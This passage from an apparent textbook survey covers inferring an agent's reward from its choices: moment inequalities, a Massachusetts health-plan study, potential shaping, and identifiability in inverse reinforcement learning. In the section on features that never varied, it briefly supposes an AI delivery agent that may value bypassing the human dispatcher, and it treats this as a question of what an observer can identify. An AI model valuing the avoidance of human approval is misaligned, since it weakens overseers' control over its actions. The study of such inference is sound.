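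Dependence between choices can lower or raise the number of agents needed. If the same agents choose on both occasions and most of them repeat their choice, only the switchers add sampling error. If 6% of agents switch to A and 4% switch away, the share again rises by 0.02, but about 960 agents are enough to make this rise 1.96 standard errors. But if groups of 20 agents receive the same weather warning, and choices within a group have a correlation of 0.1 on each occasion, each choice adds less information and the requirement rises from 4,800 to about 13,900.

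An observer can choose test questions to narrow the interval, but each further improvement tends to need more data as a bound gets closer to the true weight. Suppose the true w is 0.3 and the observer wants to lower the upper bound from 0.5 to 1/3. A comparison in which A's advantage changes by −1 in time and 3 in risk could do this, but the index gap would change by only 3w − 1 = −0.1. If each minute of index gap moves the share by 0.2, A's share falls by 0.02, which takes about 4,800 choices per occasion to detect. Lowering the bound to 0.31 would require a comparison that changes the gap by about −0.03, and roughly 46,000 choices per occasion.

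### Health insurance in Massachusetts

Pakes and Porter applied their inequalities to Commonwealth Care, a Massachusetts programme that let people on low incomes choose among subsidised private health plans. They asked whether people become less sensitive to price when their income rises. They compared people with incomes of one to two times the federal poverty level ($10,830 in 2010) with people at two to three times that level.

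In their model, the index of a plan is minus its price for someone in the lower group, and minus (1 + γ) times its price for someone in the higher group. Setting the lower group's price weight to 1 assumes that people prefer cheaper plans. If γ is zero, both groups respond to prices the same way, and if it is −0.5, a dollar counts half as much for the higher group. (The manuscript's equation attaches γ to the lower group, but the explanation beneath it and the interpretation of the results attach it to the higher one.) Each person can also have a constant liking for each plan.

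The data came from regions with four insurers, each offering one plan. Large price changes made the study possible. The insurer BMC had over a third of the market in 2010. It raised its average monthly price from below $50 that year to over $90 in 2012, lost almost half its subscribers, and cut the price to just over $40 in 2013. Its network of doctors and hospitals did not change much during this time, so the price changes are unlikely to reflect changes in quality. Pakes and Porter compared each person's choices in 2010 and 2012, and in 2012 and 2013. They left out people who moved between regions or whose available plans changed. Another insurer, Network Health, dropped the state's largest medical system in 2012, so they treated its plan as a different plan from then on.

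This left 13,169 pairs of choices. Four plans can form 14 groups of one, two or three, and each group gives one possible ranking inequality. For any candidate value of γ, an inequality applies only to pairs of choices in which the plans in the group gained most. Pakes and Porter used two instruments, one for each pair of years, which turned the 14 inequalities into 28. They then applied the Andrews and Shi method with squared violations and bootstrap critical values.

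The 95% confidence interval for γ runs from −0.79 to −0.31. A dollar of price therefore counts for 21 to 69 cents in the higher-income group and a full dollar in the lower-income group. Because the interval excludes zero, Pakes and Porter reject the hypothesis that price sensitivity does not depend on income. These figures come from their September 2021 manuscript and may differ from those in their 2024 article.

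An example with two plans and invented prices shows where such bounds come from. Some people move from the lower group to the higher one while BMC goes from $10 to $50 more expensive than its rival. BMC's relative index changes by 10 − 50(1 + γ), so if its share falls among them, γ must be above −0.8. Others make the same move while the price difference grows only from $20 to $30. If BMC's share rises among them, 20 − 30(1 + γ) must be positive, so γ must be below −0.33.

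People who stay in one income group tell us almost nothing about γ. Their index changes are the price changes times a constant, so the ranking of the plans is the same for every γ above −1. The interval therefore depends on people whose income group changed, and stationarity has to hold for them. That assumption is debatable, because a new job can raise income and also change which clinics are convenient. The fixed effect would not capture the change in convenience.

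If people stay with BMC because switching is a nuisance, this inertia may also make them look insensitive to price. In the health plan study described earlier, *Unobserved Heterogeneity, State Dependence, and Health Plan Choices*, Pakes, Porter and colleagues (2021) infer much smaller switching costs than standard methods do. This makes inertia less worrying, but the model used for the interval ignores it.

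Pakes and Porter also tried the cyclic monotonicity inequalities of Shi and colleagues. With the same two instruments, these give only two inequalities, one for each pair of years. Both are linear in γ, so each can bound it from only one side. Together they gave the same lower bound as before and no upper bound. The resulting set includes zero, so with the same people and prices, these weaker inequalities could not rule out that income has no effect on price sensitivity. With other instruments, cyclic monotonicity did give some information about the upper bound, so part of the difference comes from how the data were averaged. For the ranking inequalities, finer instruments gave test statistics with a similar shape but different exact values.

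### Claims that hold for every weight

The insurance interval is wide, but it is enough to answer the question because every value in it is negative. The same reasoning applies to the delivery agent, where w is between 0.25 and 0.5. Suppose one option saves one more minute than its rival but avoids one unit less risk, a difference of (1, −1). Its index minus the rival's is 1 − w, which is between 0.5 and 0.75, so it has the higher index for every w in the set. For a difference of (1, −3), the gap is 1 − 3w, which falls from 0.25 at w = 0.25 to −0.5 at w = 0.5, so the data do not determine which option has the higher index.

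With one unknown weight, we only need to check the two ends of the interval, because the gap changes linearly between them. With several weights, we find the smallest and largest gaps over the whole set. If both have the same sign, the comparison is settled.

The set supports predictions about changes in the agent's choices. If A's advantage over B changes by (1, −1) and stationarity continues to hold, A's share cannot fall for any w in the set, so an agent that chose A 60% of the time before the change will choose it at least 60% of the time afterwards. The set does not determine whether the new share will be 61% or 95%. A higher index also does not mean that the agent will usually choose that option, because the agent may have a strong standing preference for the other one.

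Questions about the objective itself work the same way. For every w in the set, the agent gives up at least 15 seconds to avoid a unit of risk, but it gives up at least 24 seconds only if w is 0.4 or more.

An observer can check any number of claims about the reward weights against a 95% confidence set without correcting for the number of checks. Whenever the set contains the true weights, which happens at least 95% of the time, every claim that holds throughout the set is true.

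### Features that never varied

Suppose the agent also cares whether a plan bypasses the human dispatcher, with a weight k of either sign. If no plan in the data bypasses the dispatcher, k is multiplied by zero in every comparison and can take any value, however many such choices the observer collects. The claim about the (1, −1) option also fails if that option bypasses the dispatcher, because its index advantage is then 1 − w + k, which can be positive or negative.

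The differences between plans must also change from one occasion to the next. Suppose plan A bypasses the dispatcher on every occasion and plan B never does. The effect of k is then the same on both occasions, so it cancels along with the fixed effects. The observer cannot tell whether the agent values avoiding human approval or likes plan A for other reasons.

Features that always change together cause a milder version of this problem. If avoiding one more unit of risk always burns two more litres of fuel, and f is the weight on a litre of fuel, the two comparisons bound only w + 2f. The sum lies between 0.25 and 0.5, but w alone could be −10 or 10. The data then can't predict choices about a plan that avoids risk without burning extra fuel.

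### Empty sets

Sometimes the test rejects every candidate, which leaves the confidence set empty. Andrews and Shi treat this as a rejection of the model. If the assumptions are correct, a 95% set leaves out the true weights at most 5% of the time in large samples, so it is empty at most 5% of the time.

An empty set does not show which assumption failed. The noise may have changed between occasions, the agents may have different weights, or the observer may have left out a feature that changed. A nonempty set does not prove that the assumptions are right either. If the noise grows with the stakes, for instance, the set can exclude the true w and still contain many wrong values. In *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, some parameter values violated none of the inequalities in the sample, so the data gave no grounds to reject the model, but other models might fit just as well.

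A very narrow set may come from unusually informative comparisons, or from assumptions so badly wrong that the test rejects almost every candidate. The smallest sum of squared violations that any candidate achieves helps distinguish the two. If it is zero, at least one candidate satisfies every inequality in the sample. If it is only just below the critical value, the set is probably narrow more because of conflicts in the data than because of precise information about w.

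### Choosing one reward from the set

Some uses, such as training another system on the inferred reward, eventually require a developer to choose a single reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, argue that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward that fits the feedback and treat it as the true one. These methods do not estimate how much harm the wrong choice could do.

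Lazzati and Metelli instead begin with what the reward is for. They define a loss for each possible answer and each reward that fits the feedback, and choose the answer whose largest possible loss is smallest. When the answer is a single number, such as how strongly someone prefers one policy to another, the solution is simple. If M is the largest value that any fitting reward implies and m is the smallest, then

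best answer = (M + m)/2 and worst-case error = (M − m)/2.

Choosing an arbitrary reward from the set could double the error, because the observer might pick one extreme when the true reward is at the other.

One example is a simulated three-lane road where a driver can meet balls, squares and triangles. A fictional person, Alice, values these items at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The algorithm does not know these values and has to estimate how much Alice prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true answer is 0.39. The algorithm has one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of individual routes, all consistent with Alice's values.

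The rewards that fit this feedback give answers from −0.62 to 1.02. The algorithm returns the midpoint, 0.2, which limits its worst-case error to 0.82, compared with about 1.64 for an arbitrary fitting reward. The true answer is 0.39, so the algorithm's actual error is 0.19. An arbitrary fitting reward could have been closer, since some give exactly 0.39. The range also includes zero, so the feedback does not show whether Alice prefers steering right, even though the algorithm's answer is positive.

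For the delivery agent's (1, −3) comparison, the same rule gives an estimate of −0.125 for the index gap, with a worst-case error of 0.375. If we have to choose between the options using the agent's weights, our loss is the value we give up by choosing wrongly. Taking the faster option could lose us up to 0.5 and refusing it up to 0.25, so refusing is safer. If we can randomise, taking the faster option with probability 1/3 lowers the worst-case expected loss to about 0.17.

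The safest reward need not fit the feedback. Suppose the feedback allows w to lie only between 0 and 0.1 or between 0.9 and 1. If the loss is the distance from the true weight, the best choice is 0.5, which can be wrong by at most 0.5, while any value that fits could be wrong by 0.9 or more. Lazzati and Metelli find this counterintuitive because researchers have concentrated on recovering rewards that fit.

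In *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues estimate a set of rewards that make an expert's behaviour nearly optimal. They can then choose from the set by a different criterion, selecting the reward that gives the expert the largest advantage over a poor policy, such as acting at random. This avoids useless solutions such as a reward of zero everywhere, but it does not make the selected reward more likely to be the true one or limit the loss if another reward in the set is correct.

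Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm handles only some problems, mainly estimating the strength of a preference between two policies. For these, they prove that with enough data the actual loss exceeds the worst-case loss by at most a small amount ε, with high probability. Their bound on the data required grows in proportion to 1/ε². More data of the same kind can shrink ε but not the worst-case loss, which depends on which rewards are compatible with the feedback. If that loss is too large, they recommend collecting additional feedback or accepting a weaker guarantee. The guarantee also requires the true reward to be among the compatible rewards, so it fails if the assumptions used to interpret the feedback are wrong.

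## Reward ambiguity in sequential decisions when the noise is known

For the two-plan agents, assuming logistic noise narrowed w from an interval to a single value, 0.31. The same assumption would not determine the reward of an agent whose choices have later consequences. Such an agent may pick an action for its immediate reward or for where it leads, and an observer can infer only the total of the two from its choices. The reward therefore stays ambiguous even if the observer knows the noise distribution and every choice probability exactly.

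### One model from two fields

Economists represent noisy sequential choice with dynamic discrete choice models. The usual version adds independent Gumbel noise to the value of each action on each occasion. The Gumbel distribution is a skewed bell curve, and the difference between two independent Gumbel terms is logistic, so this version is the sequential counterpart of the logistic model. It has no separate fixed effects, because a constant preference for an action counts as part of that action's reward.

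Machine learning researchers more often use maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent faces no noise but gets a bonus for randomising. The bonus is the entropy of its choice probabilities, −Σ p log p, which is zero if the agent always takes the same action and largest if it takes all actions equally often.

As noted earlier, the two models give the same formula for the choice probabilities. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves this by deriving the same equations from each. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s, apart from the noise, and let V(s) be the value of being in s before choosing. With a discount factor β, both models give

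Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β × expected V(next state)

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, b)

P(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, b),

where the sums run over all actions b. The first two lines make up the soft Bellman equation, so called because the logarithm of a sum of exponentials is a smooth version of a maximum. The third line is the softmax rule.

For two actions with values of 1 and 0, the rule gives probabilities of 73% and 27%, and V is log(e + 1), or about 1.31. In the economists' model, V exceeds 1 because the agent can take the second action when the noise makes it the better choice. In the maximum-entropy model, the agent's expected value of 0.73 and entropy bonus of 0.58 add up to 1.31. The match requires Gumbel noise with a mean of zero and a scale of one, and an entropy bonus with a weight of one.

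### Rewards that no choice can separate

Let F be any function that assigns a number to each state, and define a new reward

r*(s, a) = r(s, a) + F(s) − β × expected F(next state).

This is potential shaping, and F is the potential. To see that it leaves behaviour unchanged, suppose that every action's value in state s rises by F(s), so that Q*(s, a) = Q(s, a) + F(s). Adding the same number to every Q in a state adds that number to V as well, so V*(s) = V(s) + F(s). The soft Bellman equation for the new reward then reads

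r(s, a) + F(s) − β × expected F(next) + β × expected V(next) + β × expected F(next) = Q(s, a) + F(s).

The two terms with the expected F cancel, so Q* solves the equation. Kang shows that the equation has only one bounded solution, which must therefore be Q*. The softmax rule depends only on differences between actions in the same state, and those differences haven't changed.

Suppose the delivery agent works from one of two depots, A or B (the letters now label places rather than plans). Each morning it stays or moves to the other depot. The original reward is always zero, the discount factor is 0.9, and the potential is F(A) = 0 and F(B) = 10.

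| Action | Original reward | New reward | Original value Q | New value Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 − 0.9 × 0 = 0 | 6.24 | 6.24 |
| Go from A to B | 0 | 0 − 0.9 × 10 = −9 | 6.24 | 6.24 |
| Stay in B | 0 | 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1 | 6.24 | 16.24 |
| Go from B to A | 0 | 10 − 0.9 × 0 = 10 | 6.24 | 16.24 |

Under either reward, the agent moves on half of all mornings. An observer who recovered the new reward might report that the agent hates going to B and loves leaving it, while one who recovered the original would report that it doesn't care where it works. Both would predict the probability of each choice correctly. The penalty of 9 for going to B doesn't affect the agent's choices because being there is worth 10 units the next day, which discounts to 9 today.

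The economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved in 2002 that, in this model, potential shaping is essentially the only ambiguity. The softmax rule can be written as log P(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Substituting for Q and rearranging gives

r(s, a) = log P(a | s) + V(s) − β × expected V(next state).

If two rewards produce the same choice probabilities, subtracting one reward from the other cancels the logarithms and leaves a potential shaping term, with F equal to the difference between the two V functions.

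The choice probabilities also place no restriction on V. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that, for any V, the formula gives a reward that produces the observed behaviour and has V as its value function. Counting unknowns makes this plausible. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find, but the probabilities in each state add up to one, so the data supply only n(k − 1) independent numbers. This leaves one free number per state. For the depots, there are four rewards and two independent probabilities.

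Magnac and Thesmar's result takes the discount factor as known. Cao and colleagues' formula holds for every discount factor from 0 up to but not including 1, so choices in a single environment cannot determine how much weight the agent gives future rewards. With a discount factor of zero, the ambiguity is harmless, because shaping then just adds the same number to every option in a state. In sequential decisions, shaping can also change the difference in reward between actions.

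### What the ambiguity affects

Potential shaping doesn't affect comparisons between policies in the same environment. Over a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the added rewards sum to

F(s₀) − βF(s₁) + β[F(s₁) − βF(s₂)] + … = F(s₀),

because each later potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Every policy that starts in B gains 10, and every policy that starts in A gains nothing, so their ranking stays the same.

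Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, use this fact to compare policies without finding the true reward. They treat log P(a | s) as if it were the reward, which means setting V to zero everywhere. This gives the correct difference in value between any two policies. For example, an observer could calculate how much the agent would lose if one of its actions became unavailable, as long as the discount factor and the consequences of the remaining actions stayed the same.

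Predictions for a changed environment are harder, but they are often the reason for inferring a reward. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had varied too little for past data to show directly how drivers would respond to a lower one. Researchers therefore inferred drivers' preferences from their choices under the existing tax and used them to simulate the effects of other tax rates.

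In the depot example, zero reward and the new reward in the table lead to different behavior if the discount factor or the transitions change. If the discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.5, an agent with zero reward still moves half the time. The new reward offsets the difference in future value at 0.9 but not at 0.5. This leaves a penalty of (0.9 − 0.5) × 10 = 4 for every morning on which the agent ends up in B, so an agent with the new reward would choose B only about 2% of the time. If the discount factor stayed at 0.9 but half of all attempts to go from A to B failed, an agent with the new reward would try the trip on about 2% of mornings, while an agent with zero reward would still try it on half of them.

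Even a small change in the environment can make a reward that fits the original behaviour perfectly imply the wrong best policy. With F(B) = 1,000, lowering the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.89 leaves a penalty of 10 for ending up in B. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that such rewards exist for any change in the discount factor, provided that actions affect where the agent goes.

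They prove the same for any change in the consequences of actions, if the reward may depend on the outcome as well as the state and action. Suppose a trip succeeds half the time. A reward of 1 either way leads to the same choices as a reward of 1,000 for success and −998 for failure, because both average 1. If the success rate rises to 51%, the first reward still averages 1, but the second averages about 21. This extra ambiguity disappears if the observer assumes the reward depends only on the state and action.

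### Fixing the reward of one action

An observer can remove the ambiguity by declaring the reward of one action in each state, an approach that Kang traces to Magnac and Thesmar. Call this the reference action. Rearranging the formula for r gives

V(s) = r(s, reference) − log P(reference | s) + β × expected V(next state after the reference action).

V is the only unknown on the right side, and the equation has a single solution. Once V is known, the formula for r gives the reward of every other action.

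In the depot example, if the observer assumes that staying has a reward of 0 in both depots, then V(s) = 0.69 + 0.9V(s), so V is 6.93 in both and the reward for moving is also 0. If the observer instead assumes that staying in B has a reward of 1, V(B) becomes 16.93, and the inferred rewards are −9 for going to B and 10 for leaving it. Both sets of rewards fit the same choices, so the result depends on what the observer assumes about staying.

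Kang stresses that a reference action is a normalisation and not a restriction, since it doesn't rule out any behaviour. The observer can therefore never tell from the data that the declared reward is wrong. A wrong value would be harmless in the original environment but could spoil predictions for a new one. Sometimes there is a natural candidate for the reference action, such as an outside option that plausibly has zero reward. Van der Laan and colleagues show that knowing the average reward of several actions in each state is also enough, for instance from a separate dataset of recorded rewards. Either way, the observer needs outside information about every state.

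### Watching the agent in several environments

Observing the same agent in a second environment can distinguish between rewards that fit its choices equally well in the first. At a discount factor of 0.5, the agent would choose B 50% of the time under the first depot reward and 2% under the second, so a few dozen mornings would be enough to tell them apart.

Each of the two environments gives a formula for the reward with its own V. If the reward is the same in both, the formulas must agree for every state and action, which gives nk equations for the 2n unknown values of V. Cao and colleagues prove that if the environments differ enough, these equations determine the reward up to a constant added to every reward.

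For the depots, discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5 differ enough. Any remaining ambiguity would need a potential F for the first environment and a potential G for the second that change all four rewards in the same way. Staying put requires 0.1F = 0.5G in each depot, so G = 0.2F. Going from A to B requires

F(A) − 0.9F(B) = 0.2F(A) − 0.1F(B),

which gives F(A) = F(B). The potential must therefore be constant, and a constant potential adds the same amount to every reward.

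*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns Cao and colleagues' condition into a test that a computer can run. The test finds the rank (the number of independent equations) of a matrix built from the discount factors and transition probabilities. Two environments with n states determine the reward up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2n − 1. In 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states, the rank was 35 every time, so the condition held. It also held on a 100-state grid when the environments differed only in how often a move went astray, 40% in one and 20% in the other.

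The method fails for anything in the environment that changes by itself. Suppose the delivery agent's state includes the weather, which depends only on the previous day's weather. We could add 5 to the reward of every action on rainy days without changing any choice, because the agent can't affect the rain. Rolland and colleagues prove that this ambiguity remains however many environments we use, even if the climate differs between them.

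Reward ambiguity may not matter for predictions. In one of the paper's simulations, an agent crosses a grid while wind pushes it off course. Observing agents under four different wind patterns did not reveal the reward, and further patterns added no information. But the recovered reward still produced optimal behaviour under wind patterns it had not been fitted to. The paper gives a second rank test that shows when such predictions are safe.

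Environments that barely differ give little information. If the second discount factor were 0.89 instead of 0.5, the agent would choose B 50% of the time under one of the two rewards for the depots and 47.5% under the other. The observer would need about 1,500 choices for that gap to reach 1.96 standard errors. Cao and colleagues warn that when the equations are close to redundant, small errors in the estimated probabilities can cause large errors in the inferred reward. The approach also requires the agent to have fully adapted to each environment while its reward stayed the same.

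### Rewards built from a few features

The reward weights used so far suggest another remedy. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of known features, r(s, a) = w · φ(s, a), where φ lists the features of taking action a in state s and w lists their weights. Two lists of weights, w and w′, produce the same behaviour exactly when their rewards differ by potential shaping, that is, when some F satisfies

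(w − w′) · φ(s, a) = F(s) − β × expected F(next state) for every s and a.

The choices therefore determine the weights if and only if no combination of the features with at least one nonzero weight is a potential shaping. This condition rules out redundant features, because a combination that is always zero is a potential shaping with F = 0. It also rules out a feature that never varies, because a constant potential adds a constant reward.

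Suppose the depot model has three features, for going to B, staying in B and leaving B. The weights (−9, 1, 10) combine them into the potential shaping in the table, so nobody can distinguish these weights from (0, 0, 0). If we drop the feature for leaving B, the condition holds. Any potential shaping built from the other two features must give zero reward for staying in A, which requires F(A) = 0, and for leaving B, which requires F(B) = 0.9F(A) = 0. The remaining two weights have a single solution, but only because we assumed that leaving B has zero reward.

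Some natural features come close to breaking the condition. Let D(s) be the distance left to a destination, and let the feature be the kilometres gained in a step, D(s) − D(next). We can rewrite it as

[D(s) − βD(next)] − (1 − β)D(next).

The part in brackets is a potential shaping term, so it has no effect on choices. With a discount factor of 0.99, only 0.01 × D(next) remains. The weight on progress therefore affects behaviour only as much as a penalty of one hundredth of that weight for each remaining kilometre, so even a large weight may be hard to estimate.

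Rolland and colleagues give a rank test for combining features with two environments. They tried it on a standard model of a firm deciding how much to invest. The state has 400 possible values and includes a productivity shock that the firm cannot influence, so two environments alone could not determine the reward: the rank was 552, below the required 799. When they also assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of output, remaining capital and investment, they recovered the true weights of 1, 1 and −1 exactly, with no constant left undetermined.

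A related approach assumes that the reward depends on the state but not on the action. Potential shaping must then add the same amount to the reward for every action in a state, which is possible only if all the actions lead to the same expected F. Cao and colleagues show that the reward is determined up to a constant if only constant potentials meet this condition, as is the case for the depots. But such a reward can't represent the fuel a trip uses or the time it takes. If the true reward depends on actions, or on a feature the observer left out, these methods may still return a single answer, which will be wrong.

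### How the ambiguity depends on the data

The size of the ambiguity depends on what the observer records and on the behavioural model, the assumed rule that turns a reward into choices. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out what remains unknown, given unlimited data, for many combinations of the two in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. The data they considered include a person's judgements of which of two trajectories, or sequences of states and actions, is better. The table leaves out rewards for events that cannot happen or that the agent never reaches, and it assumes that rewards do not depend on the outcome of an action.

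| Data | What remains ambiguous |
|---|---|
| An optimal policy that uses every best action | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| A softmax policy | Potential shaping |
| Exact total rewards of complete trajectories | Potential shaping with F = 0 in every starting state |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Potential shaping with the same F in every starting state |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments | Nothing |
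| Noiseless comparisons of trajectory fragments | The scale of the reward, and in some environments more |

Optimal behaviour leaves the reward most ambiguous. An agent that always goes to B and stays there would do so whether each day in B gave a reward of 1 or 100. Such data show which policy is best but usually not how the others rank. Softmax behaviour is more informative because the agent sometimes takes worse actions, and the worse an action is, the less often the agent takes it. The result for softmax policies also covers the Boltzmann-rational model, in which the agent applies the softmax rule but values the future as if it would act optimally from then on.

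In the noisy comparisons, the probability of preferring one trajectory to another is a logistic function of the difference between their total rewards. These comparisons reveal more than noiseless ones because the frequency of mistakes shows how large the difference is. Skalse and colleagues caution that many other kinds of noise do not have this property.

Fragments remove the ambiguity because they can stop before the potential cancels. Suppose a person compares a single move from A to B with a single day spent in A. With zero reward, the person would prefer each half the time. With the reward from the table, the move has a reward of −9, so the person would prefer it about once in 8,000 comparisons. Complete trajectories from A cannot separate the two rewards, because the shaping terms always add up to F(A) = 0. But fragments separate them only if the person judges just what happens within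 the fragment. If the person also counts the advantage of ending up in B, which has a discounted value of 9, the two values cancel and the ambiguity returns.

Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two data sources reduces the ambiguity whenever each contains information the other lacks. They add that most sources leave similar ambiguities in a fixed environment, so data from several environments may help more than another kind of data from the same environment.

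### Agents that do not discount at a constant rate

The result that shaping doesn't affect the best policy in the original environment depends on exponential discounting, in which each further step of delay shrinks a reward by the same factor. Behavioural research suggests that people are better described by hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward t steps away has weight 1/(1 + kt) for some positive k, so each further step shrinks it by a smaller proportion. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that choices then generally do not reveal enough to identify the best policy, even in the same environment.

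Skalse and Abate illustrate hyperbolic discounting with a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits 30, and going home 0. With k = 1, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so buying looks worthwhile. Once the person has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals. For all other kinds, a behavioural model must also specify how the agent handles its future changes of mind, and Skalse and Abate analyse three such models.

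Choices may not identify the best policy. Suppose the person applies the softmax rule at each step to whatever plan looks best at that moment. Their choices then show that buying is worth 1 more than going home, and that exercising later is worth 1 less than going home. A different reward also fits these choices: 1 for buying, −1 for exercising and 0 for the benefits. This second person enjoys having a membership and never wanted to exercise. Judged from the start, the first person's best plan is to buy and exercise, while the second's is to buy and go home. They behave identically, so an assistant that learned from their choices could not tell which of them would welcome encouragement to go to the gym.

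## Sequential decisions when the noise or the decision rule is unknown

The results on sequential choice so far assumed that the observer knows the noise distribution and the rule the agent uses to turn its reward into actions. When choices are isolated, moment inequalities let an observer proceed without knowing the noise distribution. In a sequential problem, however, the index is only part of an action's value to the agent.

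### Why the inequalities do not carry over directly

An agent that looks ahead compares two plans by their total values. The gap between them is

total gap = index gap + β × (expected future value after A − expected future value after B),

where β is again the discount factor. If the noise is additive and stationary, Manski's argument applies to this total: when the total gap rises, A's share cannot fall. But the observer can no longer calculate the total gap for a candidate w from the features alone. Future value depends on the weights, on the transition probabilities and on the noise distribution itself. As *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) explains, the noise in these models also represents the agent's uncertainty about its future payoffs.

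Take the comparison in which A's index gap changes by 1 − 2w. Suppose that on the first occasion both plans lead to the same situation tomorrow. On the second, choosing plan A drains the van's battery and leaves only plan B for tomorrow, while choosing B keeps both plans available. Suppose also that tomorrow's plans have equal indices, the discount factor is 0.9, and the noise is Gumbel with mean zero. Having two plans is worth more than having one, because the agent can take the one with the higher noise draw.

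| Scale of the noise | Discounted value of keeping both plans | w at which A's total gap stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 1.25 | −0.12 |

If A's share rises, w must be below the number in the last column, and if it falls, w must be above it. An observer who doesn't know the noise doesn't know which row applies. A rise still puts w below 0.5, because keeping a choice open never has negative value, but a fall gives no bound. The rule for isolated choices would put w above 0.5 after a fall, which can be wrong. For example, if the true w is 0.3 and the noise has a scale of 1, A's total gap changes by 0.4 − 0.62 = −0.22, so its share falls even though its index gap rises.

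Fixed effects cause a second problem because they enter the future value and so no longer cancel from the comparison. Keeping both plans is worth 2.74 to an agent with a standing preference of 3 for plan A and 0.62 to an agent with no preference, so the first agent loses much more by draining the battery.

The original inequalities still work in some sequential problems. A final decision, such as the last delivery before the warehouse retires a van, has no future to value. If both plans lead to the same future, the future values cancel on each occasion. They also cancel between occasions if the futures differ in value by the same amount each time, as when a road closure slows plan A for one morning and affects nothing later. An observer can check whether the agent looks ahead by keeping today's plans the same and changing only what they make possible tomorrow. If the noise is stationary and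 the choices change, future value is affecting them.

The same obstacle affects predictions. For panel models without this kind of planning, Gao and Wang bound the distribution of the unobserved terms and use the result to bound choice probabilities after features change. If the agent plans ahead, the change may also alter its future value, so the observer needs a model of the whole decision problem.

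### Solving the decision problem without knowing the noise

*Semiparametric Inference in Dynamic Binary Choice Models* (Norets and Tang, 2014) provides such a model for two actions and a finite number of states. The observer knows the discount factor and can estimate the transition and choice probabilities. The noise can have any distribution with a positive density and a mean of zero, but the distribution must be the same in every state, and the noise must be independent over time, given the states.

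The method replaces the unknown distribution with a short list of numbers. Suppose the agent picks A 40% of the time in one state and 60% in another. It picks A whenever the noise in favour of B is smaller than A's total gap, so the total gaps in the two states are the 40th and 60th percentiles of that noise, called cutoffs. The future value also depends on how large the noise is when it changes the agent's choice, and the average noise beyond each cutoff measures this. The observer therefore needs only two unknown numbers per state, the cutoff and this average.

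These numbers must be consistent with each other. In the example, 20% of the noise falls between the two cutoffs, so the average of that 20% must also fall between them. The average of the noise above the highest cutoff must be greater than that cutoff, and the average of the noise below the lowest cutoff must be less than that cutoff. Norets and Tang prove that if the numbers meet these conditions and the overall mean is zero, some noise distribution produces them. For given choice probabilities, all the conditions are linear in the unknowns, including the rewards. A linear program can therefore test whether a candidate reward belongs to the identified set, much as Mbakop's finite list of noise regions allowed a test of a candidate w.

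Norets and Tang tried this on a standard model from Rust (1987), in which a manager decides whether to replace a bus engine, given its mileage. The model has 90 mileage levels, and maintenance costs change linearly with mileage. They generated choice probabilities with logistic noise and then dropped the assumption about the noise's shape. The identified set for the two cost parameters included values five times as large as the true ones. When they also dropped the assumption of linear costs, the set included costs more than a thousand times too large. The manager replaces a nearly new engine only about once in 10,000 decisions, so the noise that triggers those replacements can be enormous without shifting the average much.

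Predictions were much less sensitive than cost estimates to assumptions about the noise. Norets and Tang considered a change in how quickly buses accumulate mileage and calculated the range of possible replacement probabilities. The range was narrow at most mileage levels but much wider at the highest ones. Requiring the noise to be close to logistic made the set of possible costs much smaller but hardly changed most of the predictions. An observer may therefore be able to predict an agent's behaviour in a new environment while remaining very uncertain about its reward.

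But this result relies on the model setting the payoff from replacing an engine to the same constant at every mileage. As with any reference action, an error in that assumption could make predictions for a new environment wrong. The narrow ranges are also specific to one model and one change in the environment.

*Semiparametric Estimation of Dynamic Discrete-Choice Models* (2016) shows that data with at least one continuously varying state variable can point identify the weights even when the noise distribution is unknown. For problems with a last period, *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* cites a proof by Aguirregabiria that choices between two actions can reveal the noise distribution. Persistent noise, which Norets and Tang exclude, requires other information. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* describes work by Berry and Compiani that allows persistent noise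 and bounds the parameters with instrumental variables, which are observed variables that the analyst assumes are unrelated to the noise.

### Noise close to an assumed shape

An analyst may be willing to assume only that the noise is roughly Gumbel. Christensen and Connault (2023), in *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness*, calculate how far a prediction could move as the noise departs from an assumed distribution. They consider all distributions within a chosen distance δ of the assumed one. Among those that reproduce the observed choices and satisfy the Bellman equations, they find the smallest and largest predictions. The search covers infinitely many distributions, but they convert it into a convex optimisation problem with finitely many unknowns. As δ grows, the bounds approach the sharp bounds for noise of unknown shape.

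One common measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(f/f*) under f, where f is the density of the alternative distribution and f* that of the assumed one. Shifting a standard normal distribution by μ gives a divergence of μ²/2, so a shift of half a standard deviation corresponds to δ = 0.125.

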